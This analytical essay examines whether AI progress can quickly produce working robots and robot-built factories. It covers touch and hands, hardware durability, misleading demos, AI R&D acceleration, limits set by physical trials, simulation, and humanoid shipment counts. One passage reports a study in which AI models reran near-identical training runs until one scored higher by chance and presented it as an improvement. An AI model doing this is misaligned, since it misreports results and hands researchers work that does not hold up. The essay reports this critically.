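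Reliability is the better argument for the gap. Ambi had collected 22 years of data from its own robots, all of it from handling packages, and the robots still dropped a package a few times an hour. Goldberg believes that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. For now, he recommends combining this learning with conventional engineering, so that robots can start useful work and collect data while they do it.

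### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, makes the best-known case against the software view in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, because human skill depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, some 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In one experiment he describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

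Brooks argues more broadly that machine learning succeeded in speech recognition and image labelling because both relied on decades of earlier work on how to capture and transmit sound and pictures in a form that people can still understand. Nobody has developed anything similar for touch. Engineers can't record it properly, store it or play it back, so a learning system has nothing suitable to learn from. Brooks is describing a hardware problem that causes a data problem. An algorithm can't recover a sensation that no sensor measured, although it may be able to work without it.

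Brooks also thinks that robot hands are mechanically inadequate. Grippers with two parallel fingers date from the 1960s and are still the most common kind. He writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. From all this he concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the answer, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming.

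Brooks's own colleague Benjie Holson prompted the quickest reply by proposing 15 household challenges for humanoids, which Brooks cites as examples of what robots could not do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported retraining the company's existing model on these tasks, mostly with under nine hours of data for each. The robot turned a key in a lock, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan. Across the tasks, it succeeded 52% of the time and completed 72% of the work on average. An ordinary image-and-text model given the same retraining, but without the earlier training on robot data, never succeeded and completed 9% of the work on average.

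Holson conceded the point in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The magazine counts 11 of the 15 challenges as completed, and Holson says the company's robots have no force sensing. He had expected the key and peanut butter challenges to require it, but cameras on the wrists let the robot judge force by watching a knife bend or bread squash. He cut his minimum estimate for useful home robots from 15 years to six. The match experiment fits this reading better than Brooks allows, since the woman did light the match with numb fingertips, though slowly and with feeling in the rest of her hand.

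The same tests also showed limits in the hardware. The robot completed three of Holson's five hardest challenges. The other two were physically impossible for it because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules did not allow. Better software would not have helped with either, but a narrower gripper or a permitted tool might have, and neither requires a hand with 17,000 receptors.

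Brooks's forecast remains open because it was about profit, and a robot that fails half the time isn't profitable. Rivière and Denain cite a possible counterexample. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to insert connectors on flexible cables, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. If that production line makes money without subsidy, Brooks's forecast proved wrong within a year.

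### Durability, batteries and cost

Lee's objection is about upkeep more than skill. He says a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and need repairs after a few days. Software cannot fix an elbow motor that wears out every week. Cotra answers that if AI could operate the bodies that already exist, it would have tens of thousands of them, with more every year. She and Lee disagree mainly about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count toward that total.

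In factories, whether hardware holds robots back depends on the part. A robot bolted to the floor needs no battery, and arms appear to last. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for GEN-1, quotes an average of 100,000 hours between failures, or more than 11 years of continuous running. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and it is an average across many machines, so a single arm may fail much sooner. There is no comparable figure for jointed fingers, and legs add battery problems and the risk of falling.

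The high price of robot hardware may be partly a design problem. The Shadow Hand, a well-known research hand, cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and support. A Chinese maker of chess-playing robots says that using AI in its engineering cut the cost of its product from around $40,000 to $1,000. A chess piece is light and always the same shape, so the saving doesn't carry over to a factory hand, but it does suggest that AI engineering work could improve some hardware too.

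### Factories that don't need humanoids

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether factories need humanoid robots at all. In *Toward deep automation*, he argues that mass production depends on chains of simple machines that each make one motion. His example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots, each making whole products, together finish one product in the time of a single motion. A line of 1,000 single-motion devices, each ten times as fast, finishes ten in the same time. If each device also costs a hundredth as much as a robot, the line produces 1,000 times as much per dollar spent on machines.

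That figure assumes the line runs constantly. If a factory needed the line only 1% of the time, while general robots could move on to other jobs, the advantage would shrink to a factor of ten, and at 0.1% it would disappear. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for parts that a robot economy would need by the million, such as motors, and weakest for installation, repairs and one-off assembly.

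He accepts that AI could transform production, but expects the gains to come more from AI that designs specialised machines than from AI that controls robots. This view supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on software, but it replaces his swarms of robots with something more like an ordinary car plant, only much better designed, and makes dexterous hands less urgent.

Drexler thinks the remaining manual jobs are hard to automate but rare. Lee thinks they are one reason people will keep working alongside robots, with a cheap machine doing 90% of a task and a person carrying over the box of parts. That may be enough for a company that wants to cut costs, but the last 10% matters a great deal for Aschenbrenner's forecast, because his factories are supposed to have no people in them. Workers directed by AI could do the remaining tasks, but only while there are enough of them.

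### How demonstrations mislead

Much of the public evidence about robots consists of videos, which show that a robot did something at least once. A robot that succeeds one time in five will produce a flawless take within ten attempts almost 90% of the time. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips, some played at varying speeds, which makes it hard to judge how fast the robot was. They single out Figure's uncut, hour-long video of package sorting as unusual. The robot in it handled over 95% of packages correctly but was about four times slower than an average worker.

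They regard slowness as a minor obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Those hours make up for the slowness only if the robot is at most 2.5 times slower than a person working an eight-hour shift. At Figure's speed, it would do five hours' worth of human work a day. At ten times slower than a person, the slow end of the range they report, it would do two.

Remote operation is a useful test if the company discloses it, but can otherwise cause serious errors. Nobody can tell from a video whether a policy or a hidden person is moving the arms, so viewers have to rely on the company to say. Occasional help is even harder to notice. Goldberg is open about the fact that Ambi's machines run by themselves until they drop something and a person steps in. For a factory, the key measure is interventions per robot per hour. If each robot needed three, at two minutes each, one person could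 look after at most ten robots, and doubling the robots would mean doubling the staff.

The most common problem with robot demonstrations is probably that the tasks are narrow. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspect that it had learned those particular locks. In another demonstration, a Berkeley robot that appeared to build an IKEA shelf only held the planks in place while a person did all the screwing. Holson warns that a new table, different lighting or another sock may make a policy fail, and estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. A demonstration is most informative when someone outside the company chose the objects and the room, and the company reports every attempt.

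### Which part of the premise holds

Aschenbrenner was mostly right that robots were waiting on software. When developers kept the same robots and changed the model, success rates doubled on Ember-0 and rose from 64% to 99% in Generalist AI's tests, which could not have happened if the arms and grippers had been the main obstacle. He also named the right starting point, since most leading systems build on models of images and text. He did not foresee how much progress would come from recordings of human hands, or that general language models would overtake specialised robot policies before anyone had automated AI research. That last development helps his forecast because it means some robot skill arrives as a by-product of ordinary AI progress.

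His claim that hardware was "well on its way to being solved" was fair for arms and simple grippers, which could already do far more than 2024 software could make them do. It was too optimistic for jointed hands, touch sensors and walking humanoids meant to work full shifts. If Drexler is right that most production needs only simple machines, the limits of robot hands affect a small share of the work. But if robots have to take over the remaining human jobs as they are now, hands could delay everything after the software is ready.

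An experiment could settle, before AGI arrives, whether software or hardware is holding robots back. Practised operators would use the best available robot hands, with force feedback, to do an ordinary maintenance or assembly job for a month at a worker's pace. If they managed it, only software would be missing. If they could not, or if the hands wore out first, even perfect control software would probably not be enough, and the date for robot-built factories would depend on how quickly engineers could design and test better hands.

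## Checking whether AI researchers could solve robotics

Aschenbrenner thinks that if human engineers fail to get robots to work before AGI arrives, hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers very likely will, because robots mainly lack good machine learning and these researchers would be excellent at it. For him to be right, the researchers have to exist by roughly 2027 to 2029, and a shortage of research effort has to be what is holding robots back. If it isn't, the researchers could still be held up by how long physical robot tests take.

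### Whether the researchers will exist on time

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

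The estimate of a doubling is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, the estimate matches Situational Awareness surprisingly well. On the essay's slower path to superintelligence, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026/27.

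Epoch AI tested whether AI could do AI research entirely without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, then presented that score as an improvement. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, came closest to the human technique's gain but fell short.

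These findings are compatible because METR measured people and AI working together, while Epoch AI tested AI working alone. AI can double a company's pace by writing code and running experiments even if people still supply the best ideas and catch the false results. Aschenbrenner's inference depends on AI that can do the research without people. However, Epoch AI's test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

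The AI Futures Project expects the remaining gap to close soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

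METR's estimate was the biggest single influence on this forecast, so the two are not separate confirmations. The forecasters were also badly surprised, since three months earlier even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. Aschenbrenner's date for AGI, the end of 2027, now falls well within the range of informed forecasts, although in February the Metaculus forecasters still expected AGI several years later. AGI could easily still come a year or two after his date if inventing new methods proves harder to automate than running experiments.

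There may also be fewer AI researchers than Aschenbrenner expects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that AI agents at OpenAI do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, and that researchers at the 90th percentile use over $7,000 worth of tokens a day. At the 2024 price in Aschenbrenner's calculation, $7,000 buys about 230 million tokens. At his rate of 100 tokens a minute, that would equal some 1,600 people thinking day and night. Prices have changed, and heavy users run more agents than average, but the gap between 1,600 and 3.1 is so large that his 100 million researchers could turn out to be a million or fewer. A million would still be far more people than work on robots today, so the inference still holds.

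### What AI has done in robotics research

Language models began with one small part of the work, writing the reward function, which is the formula that scores each attempt in reinforcement learning. A bad formula teaches the robot the wrong behaviour. *RLE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents as robotics engineers, cites Eureka as an example of a system in which a language model writes the formula. Eureka's successor, DrEureka, also used the model to set how much friction, mass and other physical properties vary in simulation. A policy trained under many conditions is more likely to cope with real ones.

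Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) looked at a wider range of tasks. The company randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave them a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where the other team believed wrong information online and gave up on the easiest method. Two teams on one day are a very small sample, and the participants were used to working with Claude, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

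Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, reported a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked almost alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands and its move to each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, while the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. The model still could not fetch the ball, because its program got the robot behind the ball but controlled the pushes poorly. A more experienced researcher wrote a program that worked. None of the tasks involved training the low-level control of the robot's movements. The gain in speed was therefore in reading, connecting and coding, and the model failed at the step that depended most on reacting to a moving object.

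In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) went much further and had AI agents run the experiments themselves, each with its own two-armed robot. With feedback from people, the agents first wrote programs that kept the robot within safe limits, judged whether an attempt had succeeded and put the objects back. The agents then worked on their own, reading papers, changing the training code, testing it on the robot and studying the results. They reached 99% success at pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into small holes and cutting a zip tie.

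That 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because the robot could retry up to eight times. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight tries. Recovering from a mistake is a useful skill, but the success rate on a single try matters more in a factory where parts need to fit the first time. The result still shows that agents can improve a policy on a real robot once people have helped to set up the experiment. On pin insertion, the agents reached 100% faster than a leading method that relies on human help.

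*SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether such agents learn or simply make more attempts, using seven language models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. On easier tasks, three short attempts did about as well as one long session with the same total time. On harder tasks, the long session did much better. When the simulated robot had a hidden fault, such as a moved camera or worn gripper pads, Claude Opus 5 gained 66 percentage points from working in one long session. Finding such faults is much of what robotics engineers do, so the result is encouraging for Aschenbrenner.

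He also expects automated researchers to pool what they learn, and there is some evidence for this. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 46.9% of the hardest simulated tasks without saved experience, and on 60.6% when it inherited another model's library of code and notes. With its own library, it did slightly worse than with none. Wang and colleagues found that mistakes in a library also carry over to later tasks, so a large group of automated researchers could spread a wrong belief as quickly as a useful one.

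In all these experiments, the agents mainly chose, combined and adjusted known methods. No experiment tested whether AI could invent a new way for robots to learn, which is closer to what Owen and Bye asked of language models. Today's agents are already useful if robotics needs only a great deal of competent engineering, but the evidence for Aschenbrenner's inference is much weaker if it needs an idea comparable to the ones behind language models.

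Automated researchers might also solve robotics without concentrating on it, because faster progress in general AI could produce better robots. Anthropic made no special effort to improve Claude at robotics between the two phases of Project Fetch, and general language models now outperform specialised robot policies on some tests. In SEAR, GPT-6 Astra's success on physical tasks rose from 41% to 88% when it controlled the robot directly instead of writing a program in advance. Much more progress is still needed, though. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), leading models failed all 25 test tasks in a simulated benchmark.

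### Why robot trials limit the pace

Better chips can make an AI system think faster, but they don't speed up physical events such as a cup falling. Each physical trial also includes putting the objects back, checking the result and sometimes repairing the robot. In SEAR, a median trial took 3.8 minutes of robot time when a finished program controlled the arms, and 12.8 minutes when a language model chose each command. Better models could eliminate much of the difference, because the robot spends part of those 12.8 minutes waiting for the model to answer, but they could do less to shorten the movements themselves.

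Chance makes the problem worse, because small improvements take many trials to detect. Suppose a researcher has a policy that succeeds about half the time and wants to check whether a change improved it by ten percentage points. For that gain to be twice its standard error, the researcher needs about 200 trials of each version. At 3.8 minutes a trial, this takes one robot about 25 hours, however clever the researcher is. A researcher who stops after 20 trials of each will often keep a useless change or throw away a good one. The behaviour of the models in Epoch AI's test matters for robotics because an AI that repeats experiments until it gets a lucky score would waste scarce robot time and hand over a policy that doesn't work.

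How much this slows research depends on how much of the work is robot trials. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to make robots work well, and would spend a share *p* of that time on trials that must run one after another. If AI does all the thinking and coding a hundred times faster but needs the same trials, the work takes 10 × (*p* + (1 − *p*)/100) years.

| Share of time spent on robot trials | Time needed instead of ten years | Overall speed-up |
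|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 years | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 5.1 years | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 2.1 years | 4.8 times |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 9.2 times |
| 5% | 0.6 years | 17 times |

If trials take up half the time, a hundredfold increase in thinking speed only halves the total. Instant thinking would save just another 18 days. Trials could take up at most 9% of the time for research to speed up tenfold, as Aschenbrenner expects in AI research. They could take up at most 39% for it to finish within four years, the upper end of the assumed delay, and taking the full four years would leave no time to start producing the robots.

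Both the ten years and the shares are assumptions. If human researchers are only three years from success, trials matter much less, and if they are 30 years away, even the 20% row gives more than six years. The calculation also assumes that AI needs as many trials as people do, in the same order. Simulation, more robots and better-chosen experiments could each change that.

### What simulation can replace

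A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, often faster than real time, without breaking anything. It can also give an AI information that no camera provides, such as the exact position of every object. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* describes how a leading AI model can use this information to write a control program, which then produces demonstrations for a smaller robot policy that needs only what a real robot can sense. Training on these demonstrations raised the success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy from 0% to 53%.

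Simulation still takes work, much of which suits AI. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that trained a four-legged robot in simulation on four GPUs. The agent had to design experiments, deal with start-up faults in the simulator and generate the terrain. A large supply of automated engineers would speed up this kind of work, since none of it needs a physical robot.

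A policy that works in simulation can fail on a real robot. In ENPIRE, all three AI agents solved the block-pushing task in simulation, two of them within about two hours, but two of the three failed on real robots. Xiao and colleagues explain that friction, the robot's response and the block's movement vary between trials and between machines, whereas a simulator behaves consistently. An agent can therefore find a solution that depends on details of the simulator without detecting this.

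Varying the simulated conditions, as DrEureka did, helps if the real conditions fall within the simulated range, but not if the simulator leaves out an effect, such as a cable stiffening as it ages. Engineers find such effects by running the robot, and can then add them to the simulator. Physical trials are therefore still necessary, but each one can improve thousands of simulated trials.

Even practice on a real robot may not prepare it for other conditions. In SEAR, agents practised each physical task for up to 12 hours in scenes they had arranged themselves. Wang and colleagues then tested the finished policies in scenes that people had set up, and the policies succeeded less often than they had in practice.

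In a footnote, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligent systems will do as much research as possible in simulation, and gives AlphaFold as an example. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes by training on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Robotics has no comparable archive of what happens when fingers touch objects. The example therefore supports the claim that AI can replace many experiments after people have done a great number of them, but gives less reason to expect AI to do without those earlier experiments.

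### What more robots can do

Automated researchers could also run many robots at once. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot and agent to eight, the time to learn block pushing fell from about five hours to two, and the time to learn pin insertion fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Learning was roughly two and a half times as fast with eight times as many robots. If the same relationship continued, a tenfold speed-up in block pushing would need about 190 robots. Two data points are a weak basis for that figure, but they are enough to show that ten times as many robots would not give ten times the speed.

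Part of the loss came from coordination. In larger teams, agents spent more of their time reading and summarising each other's work, and each robot spent more time idle. The number of tokens needed for success also grew faster than the number of robots. Better agents could reduce this waste, but they would still sometimes have to wait, because the result of one experiment often determines which one is worth doing next.

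Testing a finished policy is much easier to split among robots. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 3.8 minutes per attempt, that would take one robot eight days, but 100 robots could do it in two hours. A large fleet is therefore especially useful for showing that a policy is reliable, which matters more to a factory than a good demonstration.

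The cost of the robots probably wouldn't prevent this. If each two-armed station cost $20,000, 10,000 of them would cost $200 million, a fifth of what the humanoid maker Figure is spending on recordings of household chores. Looking after the robots could be harder. People helped to build the checking and resetting programs in ENPIRE, and in SEAR a person arranged every test scene and confirmed every result. But the agents in SEAR had to learn to reset each practice task, so agents are already taking over some of this labour. If each new task still took a person a day to set up, the supply of technicians would soon limit the research.

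### Whether the answer about computing power carries over

AI research is similarly limited by the computing power available for experiments. Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could use that computing power at least ten times as effectively. They could test ideas on small models, avoid mistakes, predict many results and use each gain in efficiency to run more experiments. He doesn't make the same argument about robot trials, and only allows time for them within the few years of delay he expects.

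The argument about avoiding mistakes applies best to robotics, and is the strongest reason to think that Aschenbrenner's few years could be enough. His colleagues at AI companies told him that getting experiments right the first time, and running only the valuable ones, would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. A robotics team could make similar savings by checking its code thoroughly and rejecting bad ideas in simulation. If trials originally took half of a ten-year programme, a threefold saving would bring the total down to 1.7 years, and a tenfold saving to less than seven months.

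A physical equivalent of a small model is harder to find. Researchers can train a small language model in hours and use it to estimate how a larger one will perform. A robot can learn to pick up a simpler object more quickly, but researchers can't reliably predict from that how it will handle a cable or a sleeve. Simulation is the nearest substitute, and the failures in ENPIRE show how misleading it can be. Scaling laws for robots may eventually help researchers predict results from smaller amounts of data.

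Good intuition about robotics may also take longer to acquire. Aschenbrenner imagines training AI to predict the outcomes of millions of machine-learning experiments, which computers can run and record automatically. At 3.8 minutes each, a million robot trials would take one robot more than seven years. A fleet of 1,000 could do them in under three days, but a useful collection would have to include many different robots, objects, rooms and tasks.

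Gains in robotics research also build on themselves more slowly. If automated researchers halve the computing power that an experiment needs, they can immediately run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A better robot policy may shorten each trial and need fewer demonstrations, but a robot arm can safely move only so fast. To get comparable feedback, robots would have to build more robots for research, which requires the factories that the research is supposed to make possible.

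His answer therefore carries over in part. Cutting robot trials by a factor of three to ten is plausible for control software, especially for arms and simple grippers that already work well, but nobody has yet shown that AI agents can do it. The results in SEAR give some reason for doubt, because part of the agents' success came from making more attempts, which is much easier in a simulator than on a robot.

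Hardware research would benefit least. If the missing piece is a robot hand that survives a year of factory work, engineers have to wear out physical hands to test it. They can test many designs at once and use heavier loads to make parts fail sooner, but they have to learn whether the heavier loads cause the same failures as ordinary use. A thousand one-month tests will not reveal a fault that appears only after ten months. If engineers have to test several designs one after another, the testing alone could take up the whole delay that Aschenbrenner allows.

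Laboratories could find out which limit they face by recording how much of the time their robots are running experiments. In ENPIRE, the robots often stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for a language model to respond. Faster AI would have sped up that research, which supports Aschenbrenner's view for the agents of mid-2026. Once the robots are busy almost all the time with trials that simulation can't replace, faster AI will make little further difference, and progress will depend on the number of robots and the time each trial takes.

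## Estimating the time from working robots to robot-built factories

Once robots work well, the rest of Aschenbrenner's "few years of delay" consists of testing them in the physical world and getting through the production ramp, the rise in output from the first units to mass production. Aschenbrenner does not say how long either would take or how many robots would be enough. Estimating the delay requires knowing how many robots the world makes now, how fast that number could double, and how much of a factory those robots could make.

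### Human workers under AI direction

In Aschenbrenner's sequence, AI-directed labour comes between factories run by people and factories run by robots. He expects this stage to be brief, but it matters a great deal to the timing because its workers, whom he described to Patel as wearing glasses and earphones, would have to build the first millions of robots.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate multiplies three factors:

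| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to physical work |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. This estimate is based on differences between existing workers and firms, not on a trial of AI direction in a factory. The factors also overlap, because a top firm probably owes part of its advantage to better staff, which the first factor already counts. Another part probably comes from better machines, which AI instructions through an earphone cannot supply. A press that stamps ten parts a minute will not run faster because AI instructs its operator. If AI direction doubled each worker's output and better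 organisation raised output by only another 50%, the total gain would be threefold.

Forethought's third factor depends on millions of people changing jobs, which would be slow for a whole economy. This delay hardly matters for robot makers, because their industry is so small that it could hire workers from other factories for years.

A company could test the idea now by keeping the same machines, product and staff, having AI instruct half the teams, and comparing a month's output after subtracting scrap. An increase in the first week would prove little, since new workers improve quickly anyway.

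### Testing robots on the job

Factory trials come after the laboratory trials that researchers need to train a robot. A customer wants to know whether the robot can keep up with the production line, who fixes it at night, and what happens when a supplier changes a part.

Early trials have been quick. Galbot, a Chinese robot maker, launched a wheeled two-armed robot for heavy loads in January 2026 and announced in March that it had completed tests on production lines at the battery maker CATL, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Two months is long enough to learn whether a robot can do a job, but too short to learn whether it will keep working for a year. Manufacturers can expand production while longer tests run, but they risk having to repair thousands of robots if a joint wears out early. Testing might therefore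 delay large orders by six months to a year, or less if customers accept that risk.

### World robot output in 2026

The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its latest count, reported on 4 December in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), adds more than 16,000 for the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000. Third-quarter shipments roughly equalled those for all of 2025, which Counterpoint put at 16,000 and another research firm, Omdia, at about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026).

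Few of these robots work in factories. In the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 19% went to service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. That is about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses, or 8,000 including service jobs. Robots that companies rent out to perform at events also earn money, so the total in paid work is higher. But some of the 4,000 are in pilot projects, and shipment counts do not show how many hours a robot works. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, so the share in factories has probably not risen since.

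Announced capacity is well ahead of deliveries at some companies. IDC (2026), a market research firm, projected that several leading makers would be able to build tens of thousands of robots a year by 2026. AgiBot, the largest, shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and Unitree more than 7,000, so both are close to that rate. UBTECH raised its 2026 target for its Walker S factory robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, but had delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds by the end of June. The American companies started from a much lower base, with Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics each shipping between 150 and 500 robots in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*.

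AgiBot's own statements allow a rough check on the counts. The company had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Omdia credits it with 5,168 shipments in 2025 and Counterpoint with 9,700 in the first half of 2026. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* puts AgiBot's share of third-quarter shipments at 28.8%, or about 4,600 robots. These add up to nearly 19,500, so AgiBot does seem to be shipping almost everything it builds. The third-quarter figure is slightly below its average for the two previous quarters, so the largest maker's output was flat and the growth came from its competitors.

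### Published figures that mislead

Estimates of first-half shipments differ by a factor of two:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000, Chinese makers only |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | More than 40,000, China only |

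The three research firms' estimates roughly agree, but the two Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the alliance's figure of 30,000, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the committee's. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 17,000, so the other Chinese makers would have had to ship about 23,000 to reach 40,000. Yet Galbot, the third-largest maker in Counterpoint's data, shipped about 1,100. Either there are about 21 companies of Galbot's size, or the committee is using a much broader definition of a humanoid.

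The growth rates sound more dramatic than the underlying numbers. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that IDC's count of humanoid shipments rose 432%, which implies fewer than 5,000 robots in the first half of 2025. The world's stock of all robots is far larger and took six years to double, according to Forethought. HumanoidMegaHub's 45% rise for the third quarter matches a comparison with the average quarter in the first half of 2026, not with the same quarter a year before.

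Labels for the robots' work can hide even more. Smart Analytics Global classes over 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial", according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint puts manufacturing and logistics at 18%. Both figures can be right if "commercial" includes greeting shoppers and paid dance performances, but only the lower one is much use for estimating factory work.

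Matching figures also don't confirm each other when they come from the same source. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) has the same third-quarter total as Eastmoney because both rely on Counterpoint. Forecasts can be similarly circular. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) bases its estimates partly on how supply chains grew in other industries, so those estimates are not separate evidence that robots will follow the same path.

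### The ramp calculation

If output starts at *S* robots a year and has to reach *N*, it must double log₂(*N*/*S*) times. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the length of the ramp. Ten million robots a year is a reasonable target, because American manufacturing employs between 12 and 13 million people, so a year or two of output would be a workforce of similar size. Going from 20,000 to 10 million is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. That takes about nine years if output doubles every year, or three if it doubles every four months.

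A newer and better starting figure is the third-quarter production rate of about 64,000 humanoids a year worldwide, which leaves 7.3 doublings.

| Time per doubling | From 20,000 a year | From 64,000 a year | Ten million a year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 years | 2.4 years | Early 2029 |
| 7.4 months | 5.5 years | 4.5 years | Early 2031 |
| 1 year | 9.0 years | 7.3 years | End of 2033 |
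| 2 years | 17.9 years | 14.6 years | Early 2041 |

The 7.4-month doubling time comes from Counterpoint's forecast that shipments will grow 210% in 2026. The increase from the first half to the third quarter gives a doubling time of about eight months, so the pace has held up so far. The two-year doubling time is Forethought's figure for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars when demand for them was strong.

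The starting figure affects the estimate less than the pace does. Counting only the 4,000 robots that went to factories and warehouses in six months gives a starting rate of 8,000 a year, which is 10.3 doublings away from the target. That adds three years at one doubling a year. Many of the robots in the larger count are small models made for shows and laboratories, and a plant that makes those cannot simply switch to making machines that lift car parts all day.

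Part of the ramp in robot production can happen before Aschenbrenner's delay begins, because companies are already expanding before robots work well. Suppose output doubles once a year until the third quarter of 2029, and robots then become good enough for general factory work. The world would already be making about 500,000 robots a year, and output would need 4.3 more doublings to reach 10 million. It would get there in early 2031 if it doubled every four months, and at the end of 2033 if it doubled once a year. Both dates fall within the 2030 to 2033 range for robot-built factories. Kokotajlo's much tighter timetable would require output to double every 2.8 months, so that all 4.3 doublings fit within a year.

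The first robot-built factory needs far fewer than 10 million robots. If a building site needed 5,000, today's output would supply them in a month. A shortage of robots would delay the hundredth such factory much more than the first. The date of the first depends on when robots can do all the jobs.

### What sets the pace

A robot maker can expand only as fast as its slowest supplier. Suppose each robot needs 30 actuators, the units that move its joints. Building ten million robots a year would then take 300 million actuators, each with a motor, bearings and usually a compact gearbox. If gearbox makers doubled their output only once a year while every other supplier doubled every four months, robot output would soon double only once a year.

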